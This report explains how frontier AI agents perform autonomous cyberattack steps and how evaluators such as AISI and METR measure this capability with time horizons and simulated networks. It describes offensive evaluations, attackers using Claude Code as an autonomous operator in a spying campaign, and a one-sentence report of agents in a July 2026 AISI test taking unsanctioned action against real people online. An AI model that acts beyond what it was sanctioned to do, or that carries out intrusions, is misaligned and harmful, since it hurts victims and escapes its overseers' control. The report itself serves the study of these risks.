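# Cyberattack capability of frontier AI: longer autonomous tasks and verified malicious use

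## What are the stages of a cyberattack, and what does an AI agent do in them?

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or steal from computer systems without their owner's permission. For decades, people did the skilled parts and ordinary software sped up the repetitive parts. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time, can now carry out long sequences of hacking steps with little or no human help when connected to suitable software, and investigators have documented attackers using them inside real networks. Researchers and governments test what the models can do and collect records of how criminals and spies use them. Both kinds of work need a common description of how an attack unfolds.

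### One intrusion, from first look to ransom note

The example here is an invented company that makes kitchen fittings and has 600 employees, two factories and a small IT department. A criminal group has picked it because every day of stopped production would cost the company a lot of money.

The group starts with reconnaissance, gathering information about who works at the company, which suppliers write to it, and which of its systems anyone can reach from the internet. Nobody at the company notices, and the group ends up with a short list of possible ways in.

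One of them works and gives the group control of a purchasing clerk's account. This stage is called initial access. The account is of little use by itself, because the clerk can open little more than supplier invoices and a folder of delivery schedules. The attackers make sure they can get back in if the clerk changes a password, and then they look around.

Everything after this point belongs to the later stages of the attack, also called post-compromise activity. The attackers have never seen this network, so they begin with account discovery, learning which accounts exist and which have powerful permissions. Privilege escalation then gives them higher permissions than the clerk's, in this case those of a technician who looks after the office computers. They use these to get from the clerk's machine to a file server, and from there towards the backups. Moving from one compromised machine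 or account to others in the same network is called lateral movement. Attackers usually have to repeat steps along the way. Here, the technician has no permissions at the second factory, so the group goes back to discovery to find somebody who does.

After nine days the attackers have found the customer contracts, the payroll and the designs for next year's range. They copy these files out of the network, lock the system that plans production, and demand money to unlock it and keep the copies private. Spies would have stopped after copying the files and stayed quiet. In both cases, the intruders have to hide their activity the whole time and stay connected to the machines they control.

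### Tactics and techniques

Analysts who describe a real intrusion of this kind mostly use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE began in 2013. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the original aim was to better detect intruders already inside a company's network. The catalogue distinguishes tactics, which are an attacker's goals at a given moment, from techniques, which are the ways to achieve them. For example, initial access is a tactic, and phishing, the sending of deceptive messages, is one technique for achieving it. If a company stops every phishing message, attackers can still use the other techniques. The catalogue also includes sub-techniques, which are narrower versions of techniques, and procedures, which are the ways particular attackers carry them out.

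MITRE currently lists fifteen tactics for attacks on company networks, from reconnaissance to impact (the manipulation, interruption or destruction of systems and data). Its October release lists 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under them (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). Studies from before the spring of 2026 count fourteen tactics, because in April MITRE split "defense evasion" into stealth and the impairment of defences (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). Comparisons of the share of attackers using each tactic before and after that date need to allow for the change.

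An older scheme, the Cyberattack Chain of the defence company Lockheed Martin, puts seven phases in a fixed order. Much of what happened inside the kitchen company would fall into the last phase, "actions on objectives". An intrusion need not include every ATT&CK tactic, and the tactics have no fixed order, so ATT&CK can describe an attacker who goes back to discovery halfway through.

The catalogue is less suited to recording whether a person or a machine carried out a technique. The entry for lateral movement, for example, is the same in both cases. In June 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported in *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* that ATT&CK had no identifier for an AI system that links attack stages together and chooses the next move by itself. MITRE has since added AI-enabled techniques and an entry for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government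 infrastructure. New entries will always lag somewhat behind attackers, since MITRE relies mainly on public incident reports and revises the catalogue about twice a year.

### Why the later stages have demanded more skill

Before breaking into a network, attackers do most of their work on their own equipment and at their own pace. If a deceptive message fails at one company, they can send it to two hundred others. Once inside, they face systems that differ from company to company. They have to use what they learn from each action to choose the next, and a mistake can set off an alarm that ends the operation. Anthropic classes account discovery, privilege escalation and lateral movement as operationally demanding because they take "significant time, oversight, or real-time decision making". Until recently, only people with technical knowledge could do this work.

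Attackers also need skill before they enter a network. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind study, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) identify three barriers that have kept complex attacks in the hands of well-resourced groups: finding unknown software flaws, writing code to exploit them, and deceiving employees in sophisticated ways. Finding one unknown flaw can take an expert months. They argue that the main danger of frontier AI in this field is that it could greatly reduce the resources these stages require, and so open complex attacks to people who previously lacked those resources. An attacker can sometimes bypass the difficult stages before entry, for instance by using a stolen password, but the work inside the network is harder to skip.

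Longer attacks are harder to complete, even when each step is likely to succeed. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, describes a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps. If each step had an independent 95% chance of success and one failure ended the attempt, the whole attack would succeed about 19% of the time (0.95 to the power of 32). At 99% per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. Real intruders, human or AI, can notice a failure and try something else, so the ability to recover from errors matters as much as the success rate of any one step.

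Earlier models were bad at carrying out multi-step tasks and recovering from errors. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025, it made small syntax errors that ruined multi-step tasks, or kept trying minor variations of an approach that had already failed. As late as February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by international experts, reported that models issued irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation, and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. By May 2026, a model had completed both of the simulated network attacks that AISI used at the time.

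### What turns a model into an agent

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file or log in to a server. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools and reacting to the results. It can do this because of the scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the basic mechanism as a loop. The scaffold passes the model a goal and a description of the situation, and the model replies with an action. The scaffold then carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. In the kitchen company, one turn of the loop might return a list of accounts, and the next might begin with the model choosing which account matters. Gertler and colleagues call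 the scaffold a harness. Others use "scaffold" for the part that developers assemble in advance and "harness" for the part that runs it, but the distinction is unclear in practice.

The scaffold has a large effect on results. Gertler and colleagues cite a set of 50 programming tasks on which the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 2% with one scaffold and 12% with another. The sixfold ratio deserves little weight, because it compares one solved task with six and the computing effort was not equalised. Other comparisons also show an effect. On a test of reproducing scientific results, for example, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks with a purpose-built scaffold and 6.7% with a general one. These figures come from coding and research work, where the documentation is best, but scores on hacking tests also depend on both the model and the scaffold. The scaffold also contains the rules about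 which actions need a person's approval, so attackers who build their own scaffold write those rules themselves.

Results also depend on the token budget, the limit on how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and every turn of the loop uses some. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's task, and billions on a week's work. A tight budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's collection of short hacking exercises, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when agents had a budget of at least 10 million tokens. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of task they could reliably complete from roughly 2 hours of expert work to 14. If a model's score is still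 rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. With a small budget, an agent also runs out of tokens before it reaches the later stages of a long attack, so the test doesn't show how well it would do in them.

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to prevent misuse. Training teaches the model to refuse some requests. Filters, often called classifiers, screen the model's inputs and outputs. Staff monitor accounts and ban offenders, and the developer may restrict who can use the most capable models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, report that Anthropic automatically blocks requests for things like ransomware, and sends riskier requests with a legitimate use through a programme that verifies defenders. Verification is needed because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. A request to map every account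 on a network could come from the criminals in the example or from a consultant hired to check the kitchen company's security.

Most of these protections run on the developer's own servers, so they do not cover an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. Official testers may also work without them by agreement. AISI's *Incident Report* describes having developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure a model's full ability. A model tested this way can achieve much more than a paying customer could get from the public version.

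### Adviser, tool or operator

"Hackers used AI" can mean very different things. At the lowest level of involvement, the AI gives advice. A member of the criminal group sees something confusing in the clerk's account, describes it to a chatbot, reads the answer and decides what to type.

At the middle degree, the AI carries out individual steps. A person has it write malware, for example, or sort stolen files and pick out the contracts. The person still coordinates the operation and decides what to do between steps.

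At the highest degree, an agent runs a chain of steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. People choose the target and the goal, then supervise occasionally or not at all. Guru and colleagues make this distinction when they describe attackers who used Anthropic's Claude Code "not as an advisor, but as an autonomous operator" in a state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic estimated that the attackers automated 80 to 90% of the effort, with people stepping in only at critical decision points. That figure measures effort, so the remaining 10 to 20% may include the decisions on which the rest of the campaign depended.

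*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) offers a finer scale, adapted from the six levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Its Level 2 covers AI that helps with planning while humans carry out the work, and its Level 5 covers AI that handles every security task in all conditions without a human. Investigators often cannot reconstruct who made each decision in a reported attack, so the evidence usually supports distinguishing no more than three degrees. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* stated that nobody had yet reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from end to end. Assessing later cases also requires identifying the points at which a person intervened.

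### Capability and use

What a model can do and what people do with it are separate questions, and each has its own body of evidence.

Controlled tests measure capability. The testers set the goal, scaffold and budget, and they can repeat the attempt and report how often it succeeds. They can also exclude human help, so that whatever the agent achieves is its own work. But the tests are simplified. The cyber ranges that AISI described in May 2026, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises, were small and undefended, and the agent began with initial access. In the kitchen company example, this would mean that the agent starts with the clerk's account and the IT department never checks for intruders. AISI cautions that such results do not establish how the capability will carry over to defended, real systems. A test also cannot show that anyone outside the laboratory has the wish,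 money or access to do the same.

Records of how attackers have tried to use AI come from developers who monitor their own services, security firms and official investigations. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on Google threat analysts' collection of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Many of the examples they list are modest, such as researching publicly known flaws, getting help with a script or making a fraudulent email more persuasive. Anthropic's study of banned accounts covers only those that left enough detail to classify. Because these records include only activity that somebody detected and chose to examine, they cannot show what share of all attacks involves AI. A rise from one year to the next may partly reflect better detection, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge about their own figures.

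A developer also tends to see only what happens on its own service. Its staff can read the attacker's prompts and the model's responses, but they may never learn whether the malicious program ran on anyone's computer. The victim has traces on its machines but may be unable to tell a person's commands from an agent's. The evidence is strongest when investigators have records from both sides and can match them.

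Because of these blind spots, an ability's absence from the records is weak evidence that models lack it. Attackers may not have tried to use it yet, or may not have been caught. Success on an undefended range is also weak evidence that attackers are already doing the same to real companies. Occasionally an event fits neither body of evidence, as in July 2026, when agents in an AISI test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet.

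## How long a cyber task can AI complete on its own?

A success rate on a hacking test means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. A model that solves 70% of a set of beginners' exercises might solve none in a set written for experts. And once the best models solve nearly every task in a set, a better model cannot score much higher, so testers have to build a new set whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. The time horizon is meant to avoid both problems by measuring difficulty in human working time. It is the length of task, in minutes or hours of an expert's work, that a model completes with a stated probability.

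METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, developed the measure for software engineering. AISI and the firm Lyptus Research have since applied it to hacking.

### From test runs to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues began with 170 tasks that a computer can mark automatically (*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, 2025). The shortest, such as picking out the script from four file names, take a professional a few seconds. The longest take many hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies on past prices.

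To find out how long each task takes a person, METR recruited professionals with about five years' experience on average and collected more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. (For times of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.) METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no human times.

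Each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer, and the decline is fairly smooth on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling of length covers the same distance. Kwa and colleagues therefore fitted this curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. The fitting procedure adjusts h and β until the curve matches the agent's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope, β, measures how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

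The formula is easier to follow in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. With natural logarithms, the odds equal h/t raised to the power of β. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1. Its odds of success then halve each time the length of the task doubles:

| Expert time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
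| 7.5 minutes | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 60 minutes | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with an h of one hour and a β of 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of h, or 15 minutes, because an 80% chance means odds of four to one. The same model's 99% horizon is about 36 seconds.

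Real curves tend to be a little flatter than this one. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a ratio of six corresponds to a β of about 0.77. Anyone quoting a horizon therefore has to give its success rate. The relevant rate depends on the attack, because failing half the time is tolerable for an attacker who can retry freely but not for one whose first mistake sets off an alarm.

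The last step is to plot the logarithm of the best models' horizons against their release dates and fit a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time. On METR's software tasks, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. The doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### What a two-hour horizon means

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work before it breaks down. METR also reports that agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

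GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of about that length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would help only with the mixed ones.

The steps in a long task also have to build on one another. METR would not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. In the kitchen company, getting from the clerk's account to the backups would be a long task because each discovery determines the next move, while searching a thousand stolen folders for contracts would be a short task done many times.

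METR suggests thinking of the human in the comparison as a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project. This matters because when Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors real software problems, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The comparison suits hacking fairly well, because an intruder is also new to the network.

### AISI's cyber horizons

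AISI measures horizons on what it calls its narrow cyber suite. The tasks ask a model to find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out what a finished program does without its source code). They cover only some of what a real attack requires. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the others. It gives each attempt 2.5 million tokens and a simple scaffold, and usually reports the 80% horizon, which is the length of task, measured in expert time, that a model would complete 80% of the time under these conditions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

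AISI follows METR's method for fitting time horizons. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) credits METR with the methodology, and AISI's May 2026 post describes the same use of success rates across the whole suite to estimate the task length at which success reaches a chosen level. The post gives no equation, so it is unclear whether AISI copies every detail, such as METR's practice of giving less weight to tasks that closely resemble one another. AISI shows the uncertainty by recalculating the horizon for 1,000 resamples of its tasks and runs.

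The *Trends Report* showed the 50% horizon rising from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. AISI called eight months an upper bound, so growth could have been faster. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every eight months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows about 34-fold.

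The change is partly due to the choice of period, since the chart in the *Trends Report* starts in early 2023, almost two years before the February estimate does. The February figure does not depend heavily on any one model. When AISI left out each model in turn, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

In May 2026 AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done substantially better than either doubling time implied. If Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon of 16 minutes was on trend in September 2025, growth at the faster rate would have raised the horizon to about 45 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview instead succeeded on every attempt at all six tasks in the suite that take an expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token cap.

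AISI did not decide whether the two models were an isolated jump or the beginning of a faster trend. They came from different companies, so a quirk of one developer's training probably doesn't explain both results. But both models were tested on the same few long tasks, and Kwa and colleagues warn that errors in horizons are strongly correlated between models, because a suite whose long tasks happen to be easy for AI will inflate every model's horizon. Two models above the trend line are therefore weaker evidence than two independent measurements would be. CyberScoop's headline, *Researchers say AI just broke every benchmark for autonomous cyber capability*, goes further than AISI did.

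### The Lyptus study

Lyptus Research found similar growth with its own tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the firm applied METR's method to 291 tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. It found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-2 managed tasks of about 30 seconds, while the best models of early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, reached about three hours using up to two million tokens.

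The study followed a much rougher one, *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), which tested models on five existing hacking benchmarks, with tasks from half a second to 25 hours. It found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes and that the horizon was doubling about every five months. *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (Peters, 2025) later listed the weaknesses of this earlier work. Each model had only one try at each task, and the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates. All the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. For the follow-up, Peters planned to run each task three to five times, pay a security expert for time estimates and add tasks built on real software flaws.

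The table sets the published doubling times side by side, with the yearly growth that each implies. METR's figures are for software tasks.

| Estimate | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | from 2023 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | from late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| Lyptus, as The Decoder reports | 50% | from 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3-fold |
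| Lyptus, as The Decoder reports | 50% | from 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Kwa and colleagues | 50% | 2019 to 2025 | 6.8 months | 3.4-fold |
| METR's data, as AISI analysed them | 80% | from late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2-fold |

All three groups find faster growth in the recent period. Their results aren't fully independent, since all three use METR's method and METR's own suite includes some cybersecurity tasks. But the tasks and human timings differ, and the recent doubling-time estimates all fall between four and six months.

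### Why the hours do not line up

Lyptus's three-hour horizon and AISI's 16-minute horizon can't be compared directly, because they describe different models and Lyptus uses a 50% success rate where AISI uses 80%. METR usually finds that a 50% horizon is four to six times as long as an 80% one, so Lyptus's figure would be 30 to 45 minutes at 80%. But that ratio comes from software tasks, and the conversion doesn't correct for the two groups' use of different tasks, different people to time them and different token budgets.

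Results from 2025 show how large these effects can be. Peters put the horizon at six minutes. A few months earlier, AI agents had entered Cyber Apocalypse, a hacking competition with more than 8,000 registered human teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that the agents could solve challenges that took the median participant about an hour. Progress in AI explains little of this tenfold gap, since the two measurements were made within months of each other. The agents' horizon would have been shorter if measured against the fastest teams, who need less time for the same challenges.

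Horizon estimates can be hard to compare, even within one line of work. The estimate rose from six minutes in Peters's first study to three hours in the Lyptus results, a thirtyfold increase in about eight months. A doubling time of five months would explain only a roughly threefold increase. Most of the remaining tenfold difference probably comes from the new tasks, timings and test set-up.

Comparing growth rates is safer. If a group's human times are all twice as long as they should be, every horizon doubles too. On a logarithmic scale, this moves the whole line up without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same.

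### The token cap

AISI deliberately set a low cap of 2.5 million tokens. Without it, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. Keeping the cap fixed also allows a fair comparison between old and new models. However, because the cap is low, the published horizons understate what the models can do.

A small token budget can greatly understate how long a cyber task a model can complete. When Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million to ten million tokens, the model's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. That increase equals about ten months of progress at the firm's estimated doubling time of 5.7 months, with no change to the model.

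AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that larger token budgets help models released from November 2025 on more than they helped earlier ones. In tests with the company Irregular, the newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed. In AISI's results, success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled. Each further gain therefore costs more than the last, but even at 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, much less than a day of an expert's time. At these prices, a criminal group would have no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

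The cap may also make growth look slower than it would with a generous budget. AISI notes that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher limits, so a fixed cap understates a new model's ability more than an old one's. The Lyptus researchers reached a similar conclusion about their own figures. The effect may be weaker outside hacking, since METR's results suggest that very large budgets do not keep improving performance on every software task.

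### When the longest tasks are too short

The 80% horizon is the task length at which a model's fitted success rate falls to 80%. If a model succeeds at almost everything, including the longest tasks, the data show no decline from which to estimate the curve's slope. A horizon of 15 hours may then fit about as well as one of 150. This happened with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the upper error bars for both models are very wide.

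Even before that point, the top of the scale had only six tasks. If a model either always or never solves each of them, failing one gives it a success rate of 83% on the long tasks, and failing two gives it 67%. One more failure therefore moves it from above the 80% line to below it. AISI also has only a few human timings for these six tasks, so its estimates of task length are least certain where they matter most.

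METR had already had the same problem with a larger set of tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May, METR's page of current measurements has carried a warning that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

Near the end of the scale, a model's estimated time horizon can fall even when its results improve. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR altered Opus 4.6's data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Fitting the model's failures on a few very easy tasks had made the original curve shallower, which lengthened the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6's results on long tasks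 had not changed, so small differences between horizons in this range deserve little attention.

A task's difficulty depends on the skill it demands as well as its length, and AISI sorts capture-the-flag tasks by both. An earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

### How far to trust the human times

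The scale is only as accurate as the human times it is based on. METR compared repeated attempts at the same software tasks and found that about 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three of the task's true length. About 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. AISI relies on estimates for most of its cyber tasks, and nobody has published a comparable error figure for them.

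Random errors of this size can inflate a model's measured time horizon, because the tasks that appear longest will include many that are shorter than estimated, and a model gets too much credit for solving them. METR roughly estimates that correcting for this could cut the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%.

Another error makes the horizons too short. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who struggled for hours and gave up. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every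 version of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test whether METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are and could make the doubling time wrong as well.

Equal multiples of human time may not be equal increases in difficulty for AI. The standard method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) instead estimated the relationship from data on 26 AI systems and 228 of METR's tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a steady pace would therefore appear to speed up across that range, then slow down.

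AISI's horizons passed through much of that range between 2023 and 2025. If its cyber tasks have a similar flat stretch, part of the measured growth required little improvement in the models' ability. But Fithian's result is for software tasks, and it would not explain why the two models of spring 2026 solved tasks of eight hours or more, far beyond the flat stretch.

### Longer tasks since May 2026

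A scale that is too short can be extended with longer tasks, as METR has done for software and AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an account in *MIT Technology Review*, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where success depended on judgement. When METR's staff asked them to design new AI evaluations, the staff found none of the designs useful.

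A computer can check the result of most hacking exercises, because an agent either recovers the hidden text or doesn't. Developers can train a model by trial and error on tasks that are checked automatically, which probably helps explain why time horizons in this field have grown so fast. Parts of a real intrusion can't be checked this way, such as deciding whether a file is worth stealing or whether it is time to leave.

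Extending the cyber scale will be expensive, because reliably timing a 40-hour task takes several skilled professionals a working week each. AISI has also been building larger simulated networks. It left them out of its horizon calculation in May because it had only two, but its newest public cyber result comes from one of them. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported in December that GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built.

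## Can AI carry an attack through a whole simulated network?

Most hacking exercises give the agent one program or small system that is known to have a weakness, which spares it part of a real attacker's work. A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion. The agent has to reach a goal deep inside a simulated network of many machines, and most of what it finds on the way is useless. In the kitchen company, it might find a technician's password in the first hour and have nowhere to use it until the tenth. It would have to remember the password and recognise the right machine when it got there.

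Models that score well on exercises may still fail on a range. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which describes a test built from complete attack scenarios, reports that models often do well on single tasks, such as writing code, but then fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests understate the operational risk. But these failures suggest that the tests overstate it, because a model can pass them without being able to combine the tasks into an attack.

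In AISI's tests from the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 did much better on separate exercises than on a whole simulated network. It solved 52.4% of the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced set of exercises, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, shows that GPT-5.4 never reached the end of a simulated company network in ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens.

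### Why long chains break

If each step of the 32-step attack discussed earlier succeeds independently with probability p, and the agent can't retry, its chance of finishing is p³². In the last column of the table, the agent gets a second try at any step that fails, which raises its chance of success at each step to 1 − (1 − p)².

| Success rate per step | Whole attack, no retries | Whole attack, one retry per step |
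|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% |
| 98% | 52% | 99% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% |

A model that succeeds at 90% of steps would, without retries, finish about one attack in 29. Testers who gave it ten attempts would see no complete attack about 70% of the time, and might well report that it could not complete the range. A model that succeeds at 99% of steps would finish most of its attempts. Fairly small improvements on single steps can therefore allow the best models to routinely solve a range that no model had solved before.

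Retries make a large difference because, if a step succeeds 90% of the time, two independent tries both fail only once in a hundred. But second tries are rarely independent. An agent that has made a mistake about the network will probably repeat it, like the Gemini model that kept trying minor variations of an approach that had already failed. Some mistakes also can't be undone, such as locking an account the rest of the attack depends on.

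Steps also differ in difficulty. If 31 steps are trivial and one is beyond the model, the model will never finish, even though its average success rate per step is 97%. But a network may have several ways forward, so that failing on one only delays the attack.

An attacker doesn't have to complete the whole chain in one attempt. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes an AI model that built on progress a different model had made earlier, which saved time and money. An unbroken run of successes matters less if an attacker can resume a failed attack from where it stopped. Testers need to reset the simulated network between attempts so that one agent doesn't start with another's progress.

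This recovery uses tokens. An agent with enough tokens for ten tries at a difficult step will get past obstacles that stop an agent with enough for one, so the token budget affects how reliable an agent appears to be.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI planted a chain of weaknesses in each of its first two ranges for an agent to find. The Last Ones is the 32-step corporate attack, which runs from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in places like factories and power stations. Both ranges are undefended, and the agent starts inside the network.

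AISI's paper *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per attempt, GPT-4o, the oldest, completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. The best single attempt by any model reached 22 steps.

In that attempt, the agent completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but only about 43% of the work as measured by expert time. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 14 hours for the whole attack and about 6 hours for the part that the agent completed. The ten remaining steps would take the expert about 48 minutes each on average, compared with about 16 minutes for each completed step. These estimates are approximate, since AISI's April post puts the whole range at 20 hours.

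On Cooling Tower, the most recent models among the seven completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 of its seven steps, and no attempt completed more than three. They were still the first to complete any of the steps reliably.

### What a larger budget buys

Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%. AISI found that the gains were log-linear, which means that the average number of steps follows a formula of this kind:

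steps = a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Each tenfold increase in the token budget adds the same number of steps. For Opus 4.6, the increase was roughly six steps, from an average of 9.8 at 10 million tokens to about 16 at 100 million. Doubling the budget added just under two steps. AISI saw no sign of the curve levelling off at 100 million tokens, and noted that an attacker needs no particular technical skill to spend more.

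If Opus 4.6 had kept gaining six steps for every tenfold increase in tokens, it would have needed tens of billions of tokens to average all 32 steps of the range. It might not have finished with any token budget, because the later steps take longer and the trend from the early steps may not hold for them. The next generation of models finished the range within 100 million tokens.

No current model can keep 100 million tokens in context at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can keep working anyway. When the record of a task passes 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaces the earlier part with a summary the model writes. This is the method for the paper's tests in other fields, and the cyber tests it draws on used a very similar one. In a long intrusion, a password the model leaves out of the summary is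 lost unless the agent comes across it again.

On the ranges, the scaffold showed the agent whether it had reached the final goal, but not whether it was getting closer. This feedback was a modest help, since a real intruder can usually tell whether they control a network.

An attacker with a fixed budget could make one long attempt or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared these options on software, mathematics, medical and general-knowledge tasks. Splitting the budget helped least on tasks where the environment keeps the results of the agent's earlier actions. They left the cyber ranges out of this comparison, but the finding probably applies to them, because an agent that starts again loses every account and machine it has gained.

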